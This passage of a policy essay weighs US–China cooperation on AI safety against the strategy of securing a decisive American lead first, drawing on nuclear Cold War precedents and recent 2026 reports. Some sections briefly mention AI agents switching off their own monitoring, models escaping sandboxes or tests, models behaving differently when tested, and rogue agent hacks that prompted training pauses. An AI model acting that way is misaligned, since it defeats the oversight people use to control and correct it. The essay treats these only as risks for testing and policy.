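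Oppenheimer admired Bohr but knew of nothing in Stalin's behaviour that gave "any shred of hope" that early action would have changed history. He thought acting on Bohr's views might still have helped the United States by dispelling its delusions about what secrecy could achieve.

AI already has a little of this openness, although no government negotiated it. American officials could test DeepSeek's published models without asking Beijing. But a published model shows only what its developer chose to release. Openness can also give away more in AI than it would have in 1944, because a model's weights are the finished product.

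### Simple locks and complex safeguards

In a 2024 article that Hatz reviews, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines cases in which the United States cooperated, or failed to cooperate, with the Soviet Union, Russia and China to make their nuclear weapons and materials safer. He finds that the technology's complexity and the two sides' trust in each other mattered most.

In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for electronic locks on warheads, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), which draws on Ding's work. This was an easy case because the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive information about American weapons. In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, even described the idea in a public speech.

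An idea this simple can be shared without close cooperation. Once Soviet engineers understood why a warhead should have a lock, they could design their own. No American had to visit a Soviet weapons plant, and the Soviets did not have to install American equipment that might secretly disable their bombs. The Soviet Union did fit locks to its weapons, though it is hard to know how much the American example influenced that decision.

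More complex safeguards are harder to share. Engineers later built locks deep inside the warhead so that nobody could bypass them without ruining the weapon, so explaining the lock means explaining part of the warhead. Protecting stocks of plutonium and uranium is also hard to teach from a distance, because the adviser needs to know where the material is and how the owner guards it. Ding finds that this kind of help requires close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, since each side may expose its secrets.

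Events in the 1990s fit his account. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together for years to protect nuclear material. American and Chinese laboratories began a similar exchange in the middle of the decade. It ended within a few years, around the time a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

These cases are better evidence for a risk dialogue than for early engagement. The Soviet Union had had the bomb for more than a decade when Washington told it about locks for nuclear weapons, and China had had one for about thirty years when the laboratories began their exchange. The United States took an interest in a rival's safety because the rival had weapons that could be launched by mistake, and in 1944 the Soviet Union had none.

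For AI, Ding's distinction suggests starting with precautions that a rival could copy from a description. One example might be a rule that an AI agent cannot switch off its own monitoring unless two people approve. Hatz notes that Ding also considers an AI version of the warhead lock. A rule about who may start a model would be easy to share, but a lock that stopped thieves from running a stolen model might have to be built into the chips. American and Chinese engineers would then need to know a great deal about each other's hardware, so the lock would resemble the later warhead locks more than the first ones.

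### Which subjects would help a rival most?

Bucknall and colleagues identify four ways in which cooperation on AI safety could backfire:

- The research could make AI more capable everywhere, including at dangerous tasks.
- It could help the rival catch up with the leader.
- It could expose other secrets. For example, a joint study of AI cyberattacks might reveal weaknesses in a country's power grid.
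- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, such as hiding a back door in shared software.

They apply these tests to four areas and judge verification research and shared protocols less challenging than shared infrastructure or evaluations. They consider only the risks of cooperation and leave its benefits to later work, so the least challenging area may not be the most useful.

Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, similarly look for subjects for unofficial US–China talks that would be unlikely to spread know-how or reveal how advanced either country's AI is. The table below combines the two studies and lists five subjects, roughly in order of how much each could help a rival's capabilities, from least to most. The order is an inference, since neither study ranks all five.

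| Subject | Help to the rival's capabilities | Other dangers | A safer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Very little | Shows what a model did and how badly its developer controlled it | Describe the event without explaining how the model works |
| Verification tools | Little | May expose details of chips and security, or contain a back door | Develop the tools in public and reward people who find flaws |
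| General testing methods | Little to moderate | May reveal which abilities a developer is worried about | Share procedures but withhold tricks that improve performance |
| Evaluations for dangerous abilities | Moderate, sometimes more | May contain secrets about weapons or cyberattacks | Test whether a model can evade human oversight |
| Alignment research | Little to considerable | May reveal how a developer trains its models | Choose methods that do little to make a model more useful |

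Incident warnings help a rival least, but they still need rules. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the two governments would have to define an incident and agree on what information to share and with whom. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, has proposed starting with "selective sharing", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Under his proposal, the two sides would exchange limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, before negotiating detailed rules on what each must disclose.

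Verification tools usually check a claim that a country has already made, such as how much compute it used for a training run, and developing them does little to help anyone train a better model. Inspectors could still learn too much while using a tool, but its designers can limit what it records. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft fly over their territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution, so everyone knew in advance how much detail the photographs would show.

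Testing is more delicate because testers try to find the most a model can do. Researchers discovered that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers to many questions. Such techniques help testers find hidden dangers, but developers can also use them to improve their products. A good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon also gives someone who wants such a model a way to measure progress.

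Guest and Williams are more optimistic about some evaluations than Bucknall and colleagues, and the difference seems to come from which ability the test measures. Guest and Williams favour sharing technical details of tests for abilities that would help an AI system escape human oversight. At the Brookings event where Chan spoke, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment similarly suggested technical exchanges on the risk of losing control of AI, on models that behave differently when they detect a test, and on building sandboxes (sealed computing environments) that reliably contain a model. Both governments want their models to stay in the sandbox, and improving the sandbox doesn't make the model more capable.

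Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, varies the most. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones they prefer. This makes the model safer but also much more useful. Guest and Williams add that research into how models work seems to have contributed to models that can handle longer texts.

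They recommend narrower subjects, such as detecting abnormal behavior in AI systems and training them not to seek power. They especially favor research on how AI systems interact. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, trading programs reacting to one another helped make American share prices plunge within minutes. If American and Chinese AI agents begin negotiating or trading with each other, neither country will be able to prevent such failures alone.

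The risk of sharing a method also changes over time. Developers in both countries have used human feedback to train models for years, so an American who explained the basic technique today would reveal nothing new. The concern applies to unpublished methods, and diplomats would need technical advice to identify them.

### Expert channels and scientific agreements

Scientists can start these conversations instead of officials. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. The Pugwash conferences that followed became the best-known example of Track 2 diplomacy. Bohr had wanted scientists to use their friendships this way, but these meetings began only after both superpowers had hydrogen bombs.

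In 1962 American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference proposed placing sealed, automatic earthquake detectors in each other's countries to register underground nuclear tests. That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted the idea in principle and also offered two or three inspections a year. Washington wanted more. The scientists had reduced the technical problem, but they had no power to settle this political dispute. The two governments could not agree on a number, so the test ban they signed in 1963 left out underground tests.

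The closest equivalent for AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023 and brings together leading Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on "red lines" that AI should not cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. Guest and Williams note that some signatories came from companies, which matters because companies would have to respect the lines. In Venice that September, participants called for research on verification, one of the two areas that Bucknall and colleagues later judged most suitable for cooperation.

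Unofficial talks can also survive bad relations between governments. NTI, an American non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, has helped run a US–China dialogue on nuclear security since 2018, and the dialogue continued when official channels were down. But Chinese experts cannot commit Beijing to anything. Chan thinks an official dialogue matters even if it is limited at first, because it gives people in China a "green light from the top" to engage.

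Governments can also promote research directly. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* notes that in June 1973 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed an agreement on scientific cooperation in the peaceful uses of atomic energy. In 1979 President Jimmy Carter and China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, signed a broad agreement on science and technology, which their successors renewed regularly for decades.

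The US–China agreement lapsed in August 2024, after critics in Congress argued that China had used American research to strengthen its military. The two governments revived it that December for five years but narrowed it to basic research. The State Department said it would not support work on critical and emerging technologies, a category that includes AI. Washington preserved scientific exchange with China by excluding the technologies over which the two countries compete most. An American president who wanted to follow Bohr's advice on AI would have to reverse that choice.

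Researchers have been much less cautious than their governments. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese scientists collaborate on AI more than scientists from any other two countries. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors for American research on AI safety, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, founded in 1998, shows the benefits and risks of collaboration. In 2015 its researchers introduced deep residual networks, which greatly advanced deep learning everywhere. The laboratory also helped China's AI industry grow, and its first head later founded a Chinese AI company.

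### Would safety talks leak capability?

Critics fear that China would use safety talks to improve its AI, and the example of human feedback shows that this can happen. The topics a side raises can also reveal information about its models, even if nobody explains a method. Guest and Williams point out that if one side keeps raising AI-designed biological weapons, the other may conclude that its models have become better at designing them. A developer that suddenly adds safeguards may also reveal that it has built a more powerful model.

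Choosing subjects carefully and keeping unpublished methods out of the talks can reduce leaks. A small leak may also be worth accepting. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that a month of progress is worth $1 billion and a catastrophe would cost the United States $1,000 billion. If sharing a safety method saved China one month, and that hurt the United States as much as it helped China, the United States would lose $1 billion. Sharing would still be worthwhile if the method reduced the chance of a catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. Nobody can measure such small changes in risk, so the calculation cannot settle a real case, but it shows that a leak alone is not enough to rule out sharing.

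A leak about how advanced a country's AI is might make the race more dangerous, though theorists disagree about when. Guest and Williams compare two mathematical models. In the earlier one, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, developers take more risks when they know more about each other's progress. In the later one, by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, this happens only when a small lead greatly improves a developer's chance of winning. Both models assume that developers are perfectly rational, so Guest and Williams consider national security a stronger reason for caution than the effect on the race.

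The leakage objection is strongest against Bohr's version of early talks and weakest against a channel for reporting incidents. Someone who opposes sharing alignment research with China can still support telling it that a model has escaped from a test.

### Would risk talks change anything?

Talks that avoid every secret may achieve nothing. Sullivan, who helped arrange the 2024 meeting in Geneva, admits that it "didn't produce any significant results", although the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work. A government can also use empty talks to look responsible while it builds as fast as it can. Guest and Williams note that some American policymakers complain of having to make concessions to China just to get a dialogue.

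Sullivan replies that even the sentence on nuclear weapons was harder to win than it looked. Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so by agreeing to it China publicly took a different position from Russia. This suggests that China put some value on the agreement, but it does not show that the United States or China changed how it handles its nuclear weapons.

Talks about dangers can also change what a government believes, but usually slowly. At a Pugwash conference in India in 1964, American scientists argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get through them. Their Soviet colleagues were sceptical. Three years later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the same argument from President Lyndon Johnson's government. In 1972 Moscow signed a treaty strictly limiting such defences, though cost and technical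 difficulties also pushed both countries towards it. If AI advances as quickly as some forecasters expect, Washington and Beijing may not have eight years to persuade each other.

James Lewis, a former American official who has negotiated with China, doubts that arms control is the right model at this stage. At the Brookings event, he said the two countries see the risks too differently and lack the data needed for such negotiations. He preferred that they discuss standards, principles and guidelines. The lack of data is also a reason to begin with technical work, since joint tests could supply some of it.

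The United States and the Soviet Union did something like this in 1988. In 1974 they had signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but it had not come into force, largely because Americans doubted they could check Soviet compliance. In the Joint Verification Experiment, which Bucknall and colleagues cite as a precedent, each country's scientists went to the other's test site and measured a nuclear explosion there. The treaty came into force in 1990.

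An AI version could be much smaller. American and Chinese engineers could agree on a tool for measuring how much compute a training run uses, then try it at one ordinary data centre in each country, on a model that neither government cares about. They would learn whether the tool worked and how much other information it revealed. Each side could also try to cheat it before any agreement depended on it.

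## Should the United States secure a decisive lead before it negotiates?

Incident channels and joint experiments require Washington to deal with Beijing while China is only months behind. Some American strategists instead want the United States to build a decisive lead first, one large enough to dictate terms or be safe from being overtaken, and to negotiate once China has no better option. Their argument also has a 1945 precedent, from Henry Stimson.

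### Stimson's paper of July 1945

Seven weeks before he proposed the direct approach to Moscow, Stimson argued for almost the opposite. He was at Potsdam, shaken by the repression he saw in Soviet-occupied Germany. His *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson)* began with the Soviet political system before turning to the bomb. He wrote that a free nation and a nation run by secret police could not have permanently safe relations. Mutual suspicion, he thought, would frustrate every joint effort, and an autocrat's successor might drop whatever the autocrat had agreed to. If the West accepted this situation as permanent, he expected another war.

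He concluded that no international organisation could control atomic energy effectively while one of its dominant members was a police state, and that the United States should therefore "go slowly in any disclosures" and look for ways to use its head start, and the Soviet wish to take part, to bring about change in Russia. He wanted Stalin to put into effect the Soviet constitution of 1936, which guaranteed free speech and assembly only on paper. Washington could raise the subject privately, encourage public discussion, and attach conditions to any loans, bases or territory that Moscow asked for.

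Averell Harriman, the American ambassador in Moscow, read the paper on 20 July. He agreed with its analysis but doubted that the Soviets would change their system at all, and his doubt troubled Stimson greatly. Two days later Truman said that he had read the paper and agreed with it. Stimson had told him that the paper was unofficial and did not even contain his "matured opinions", so it is weak evidence of a settled policy. By September Stimson shared Harriman's view and thought that demanding reform in return for the bomb would make reform less likely.

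### The same argument for AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for a decisive lead in AI in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He starts with the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the difference to coalition technology that was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so he thinks a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He thinks such a lead might allow the United States to find and destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before they could be launched.

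If ten years of military progress took one year, a two-month lead would equal only about twenty months of progress at the ordinary pace, far less than the coalition's lead over Iraq. But Aschenbrenner adds that if AI rapidly improves itself, a lead of only months could be decisive.

He also wants a long lead for safety, because a country two years ahead could pause for six months at a dangerous point. He considers an early treaty fanciful because the incentive to cheat would be too strong. If a few months' lead in AI decides everything, a country could gain far more by cheating than either superpower could have gained in the 1980s by secretly adding to its thousands of warheads.

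Situational Awareness therefore proposes a deal only once it is clear that the United States will win. Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the technology's spread. Unlike Stimson in July 1945, Aschenbrenner would not ask for political reform. But China would have to rely on an American promise when the United States had become strong enough to break it, which is the power shift that Patell and Guest describe.

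Aschenbrenner's precedent is Washington's offer of civilian nuclear technology to countries that gave up the bomb. That bargain helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. But the Soviet Union was already a nuclear power when it helped negotiate the bargain, so it shows two rivals restraining other countries, not a leader restraining its main rival.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a similar strategy in a 2024 essay, which the physicist Max Tegmark quotes and attacks in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). According to Tegmark, Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI for military superiority and share the benefits with a growing number of countries that supported its strategy for promoting democracy. Eventually its worst adversaries would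 be so isolated that they would do better to give up the competition. *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* describes a further step, in which the coalition would use AI to defeat censorship and so help to democratise those countries. This goal comes close to Stimson's in July 1945. China's leaders would have good reason to refuse benefits that came with a plan to end their rule.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) sets a more limited goal, a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It argues that the United States could achieve this through tighter chip controls and action against distillation. The company supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety in the meantime, but thinks they will go best when the United States has a large advantage. It also rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won for good.

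Other supporters of American leadership don't want to delay talks. Allison reports that American national security experts almost unanimously believe the country must stay ahead in AI, but he still recommends exploring arms control with China. Bessent, who called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, is also running the AI dialogue.

### The Paris summit of 1960

One Cold War source for the idea that talks cannot replace strength is a speech John F. Kennedy gave in June 1960, while he was running for president. The Paris summit had collapsed a month earlier, after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Kennedy said in the speech, which ChinaTalk quotes, that "words and discussion are not a substitute for strength". He argued that the summit could not have succeeded, because the United States had gone into it unprepared and without a strategy backed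 by strength.

The summit is poor evidence for this argument, because the United States was well ahead in nuclear forces in 1960 and Eisenhower knew it. The "missile gap" in Moscow's favour that Kennedy campaigned on did not exist. If Barnhart is right that Eisenhower's display of American spying humiliated Khrushchev, a country that wants to negotiate from strength should avoid displaying that strength.

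Kennedy did not want to put off talks until the United States was stronger, either. In the same speech he called for a new arms control research institute and suggested bringing China into the talks on a nuclear test ban.

### What the American monopoly achieved

From 1945 to 1949 the United States had a much longer lead in atomic weapons than it has now in AI, but the Soviet Union did not accept its terms. The Soviets opposed the Baruch Plan, tightened their hold on Eastern Europe, and blockaded West Berlin in June 1948. The American monopoly may have restrained Stalin in ways that are hard to see, since he avoided war with the United States. But he still built his own bomb and did not reform his government.

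A supporter of the lead-first strategy can reply that the American lead was never decisive. The United States had too few bombs to disarm or occupy the Soviet Union, and Aschenbrenner imagines a far more powerful advantage. This is a fair reply, but it means that the 1940s provide no evidence that the strategy works, because the attempt was too weak to test it. American officials in 1945 also expected more leverage from the bomb than they got, and their successors could misjudge an AI lead in the same way.

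Even an overwhelming advantage does not guarantee political results. The United States had far better technology than the Taliban and still withdrew from Afghanistan after twenty years, because it was fighting for limited aims and was not willing to do whatever it took to win.

### Would China let it happen?

A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive lead might attack the rival's AI programme. In *A Cold War Model for AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt (2025) think that if China were about to build superintelligence first, Washington might reasonably threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres, whether or not Beijing could control what it was building. They expect Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin to reason the same way about an imminent American monopoly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Alexandr Wang developed the idea in a longer paper the same month and called the resulting standoff "mutual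 assured AI malfunction".

States have sabotaged technology they feared. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and experts widely attribute the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, to the United States and Israel. But in both cases the attackers were stronger than their target, whereas China would be attacking a stronger country that could retaliate. Stalin never tried to sabotage the American bomb programme on a comparable scale.

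Aschenbrenner expects the incentives to strike first to be "tremendous", and his final offer to China is partly meant to prevent a last desperate attack. His timing makes such an attack difficult to prevent, because Chinese leaders would become afraid as the American lead grew, but the offer would come only after Washington was sure of winning.

James Fearon doubts the lead would be so decisive. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even very advanced AI would not let a country reliably destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons. The attacker could never rehearse this under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its systems from networks. If so, the United States could become much richer and stronger than China and still be unable to invade it safely.

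If Fearon is right, China has less reason to sabotage American AI, but also less reason to accept American terms. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so Beijing might attack to prevent a first strike that was never possible. A lead-first strategy therefore works only if Chinese leaders are worried enough to make concessions but not so worried that they attack, and nobody knows how to bring that about.

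Mueller lists three ways to discourage an attack: protect the target, threaten to retaliate, or reassure the rival. Threatening to retaliate does little to deter sabotage that nobody can trace. Reassurance might involve openness or sharing technology, both of which require some contact before the lead is complete. So even a government that wanted to postpone negotiations would have a reason to start talking early.

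Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is when nobody knows how close anyone is to very powerful AI, and that a faster and more open race would shorten it. Her argument depends on openness, though, and a country trying to build a decisive lead would want to hide much of its progress.

### Would the leader use its lead for safety?

Tegmark's main objection is that winning the AI race may be worthless. He calls it a "suicide race" because he expects companies to build AI that matches people at essentially all mental tasks before anyone knows how to control it. Both countries would then lose, whoever got there first. He wants each country to impose binding safety standards on its own companies out of self-interest and harmonise them with others later.

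Situational Awareness also describes extreme safety risks, but Aschenbrenner expects that a country with enough time will manage them. He and Tegmark also fear different outcomes. Someone who mainly fears that the Chinese Communist Party will use AI to make its rule permanent will accept more risk to stay ahead than someone who mainly fears losing control of AI.

Both sides agree that a close race is bad for safety. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, says commercial competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. *Against racing to AGI*, a preprint that Leonard Dung co-wrote, argues that supporters of racing underestimate its risks, overestimate what the winner would gain, and neglect the alternatives. Anthropic accepts that a close race would push companies to release models without prudent testing, but concludes that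 the United States should widen its lead.

A long national lead would not remove that pressure, because American companies also compete with one another. A company that is a year ahead of China but a month ahead of an American rival can pause for only a month before the rival overtakes it. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development. Washington could use a national lead for safety only if it could slow all the leading American companies together.

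Individual companies have made small sacrifices. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in July. Anthropic was the second of the leading companies to disclose such a pause.

In November, Anthropic delayed a training run without an incident to prompt it, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the relevant passage from Amodei's essay. The company put off pretraining, the first and most general stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where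 leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished one set of models and not been ready to start the next, which outsiders cannot easily determine.

The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's delay of its training run will postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the true figure is only slightly higher, because Anthropic's research continues while the training run waits. The estimate does not include the other benefit Anthropic wanted, six weeks of security work, which could matter a great deal if it prevented the theft of the new model's weights.

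Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls this hopelessly inadequate. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are this short because researchers could keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly worse.

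These delays are much shorter than what several people think is needed for safety. Aschenbrenner's example was a six-month delay, which would fit within an eight-month lead but not a two-month one. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

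Lifland, Halstead and colleagues point out in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that the United States might be able to slow down for longer than its lead suggests, because Chinese companies would then have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. Nobody knows how much this would slow China. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, which is plausible for precautions that take weeks or a few months.

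### Comparing three strategies

The United States could negotiate now and hold off on new restrictions against Chinese AI, build its lead first and negotiate later, or negotiate while building its lead. The table below compares these strategies under simple, invented assumptions. AI becomes decisive in two years on the short timeline and ten on the long one. A deal on mutual limits takes two years to negotiate, and a decisive lead takes three years to build. A willing rival would accept fair limits that it could verify, while an unwilling one would refuse as long as it hoped to catch up.

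| | Talk now | Lead first | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short timeline, willing rival | A deal just in time | No deal, because AI becomes decisive before talks begin | A deal, unless restrictions delay it too long |
| Short timeline, unwilling rival | No deal and a smaller lead | No deal but a larger lead | No deal, a larger lead and a channel for emergencies |
| Long timeline, willing rival | A deal by about year two | A deal by about year five, if the rival is still willing | A deal by year two or somewhat later |
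| Long timeline, unwilling rival | No deal unless the rival changes its mind | A deal by about year five if the lead works, or sabotage if the rival panics | The same, with more chance to reassure the rival |

Doing both at once looks safest in the table because it never gives the worst result, but the restrictions may make a willing rival less willing. Suppose a deal would be worth 100 points to the United States. Without a deal, a large lead would be worth 30 points and a small one 10. Suppose also that there is an even chance that China is willing to make a deal, and that an unwilling China never agrees. If China is willing, talking now produces a deal 60% of the time, while doing both produces one only 40% of the time because China resents the restrictions.

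With these numbers, talking now has a 30% chance of a deal and is worth 37 points on average. Doing both has a 20% chance of a deal but is worth 44 points, because the United States would have a larger lead if the talks failed. If the chance that China is willing were 90%, talking now would be worth about 59 points and doing both about 55. The two strategies are equally good when that chance is about 77%.

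Building a lead first is also worth 30 points without a deal, so it beats doing both only if the chance of a deal after waiting is higher than 20%. If waiting brought a 5% risk of sabotage or war, which would subtract 200 points, the chance of a deal would have to be above 34%.

### The assumptions that decide the answer

The choice depends heavily on how much time is left, and forecasts of that differ by about twenty years. Many people who want a lead first also expect powerful AI soon, which would leave little time to build the lead. If the lead is measured by how long ago American models reached China's present level, it can grow by at most one month every month, and only if China makes no progress. If China advanced at half the American pace, an eight-month lead would take eight months to reach Anthropic's lower target of 12 months and 32 months to reach its upper target of 24. Starting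 in May 2026, when Anthropic published those targets, the United States would reach the upper one in January 2029.

Washington would also need to keep its policy steady for years. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of Aschenbrenner's forecasts, finds that the United States loosened its export controls, although he had expected it to become more protective. The government then tightened the rules on rented chips in November 2026. The American advantage in compute is the best reason to think a longer lead is possible, but a president who allows chip sales to China for other reasons could give much of that advantage away.

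There is little evidence that a longer lead would make China more willing to accept limits, and the Soviet Union accepted limits on its nuclear weapons only when it was near parity with the United States. An AI lead could be more persuasive than the nuclear lead was, but no country has had one large enough to test this.

Evidence on whether China is willing now is mixed. Beijing has agreed to talk and to set up an incident channel, but has accepted no limit on its AI. To test China's willingness, Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. The pause would buy time and show that the United States is serious. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. This reverses Aschenbrenner's order and carries the opposite risk, that a few months' lead could disappear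 during negotiations.

Amodei now wants the United States to seek a lead and negotiate at the same time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, and supports working with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Beijing tolerated this combination at Shenzhen, but the talks there covered guardrails and warnings, which require China to give up very little. China might be much less willing to limit its own AI while the United States was trying to hold it back.
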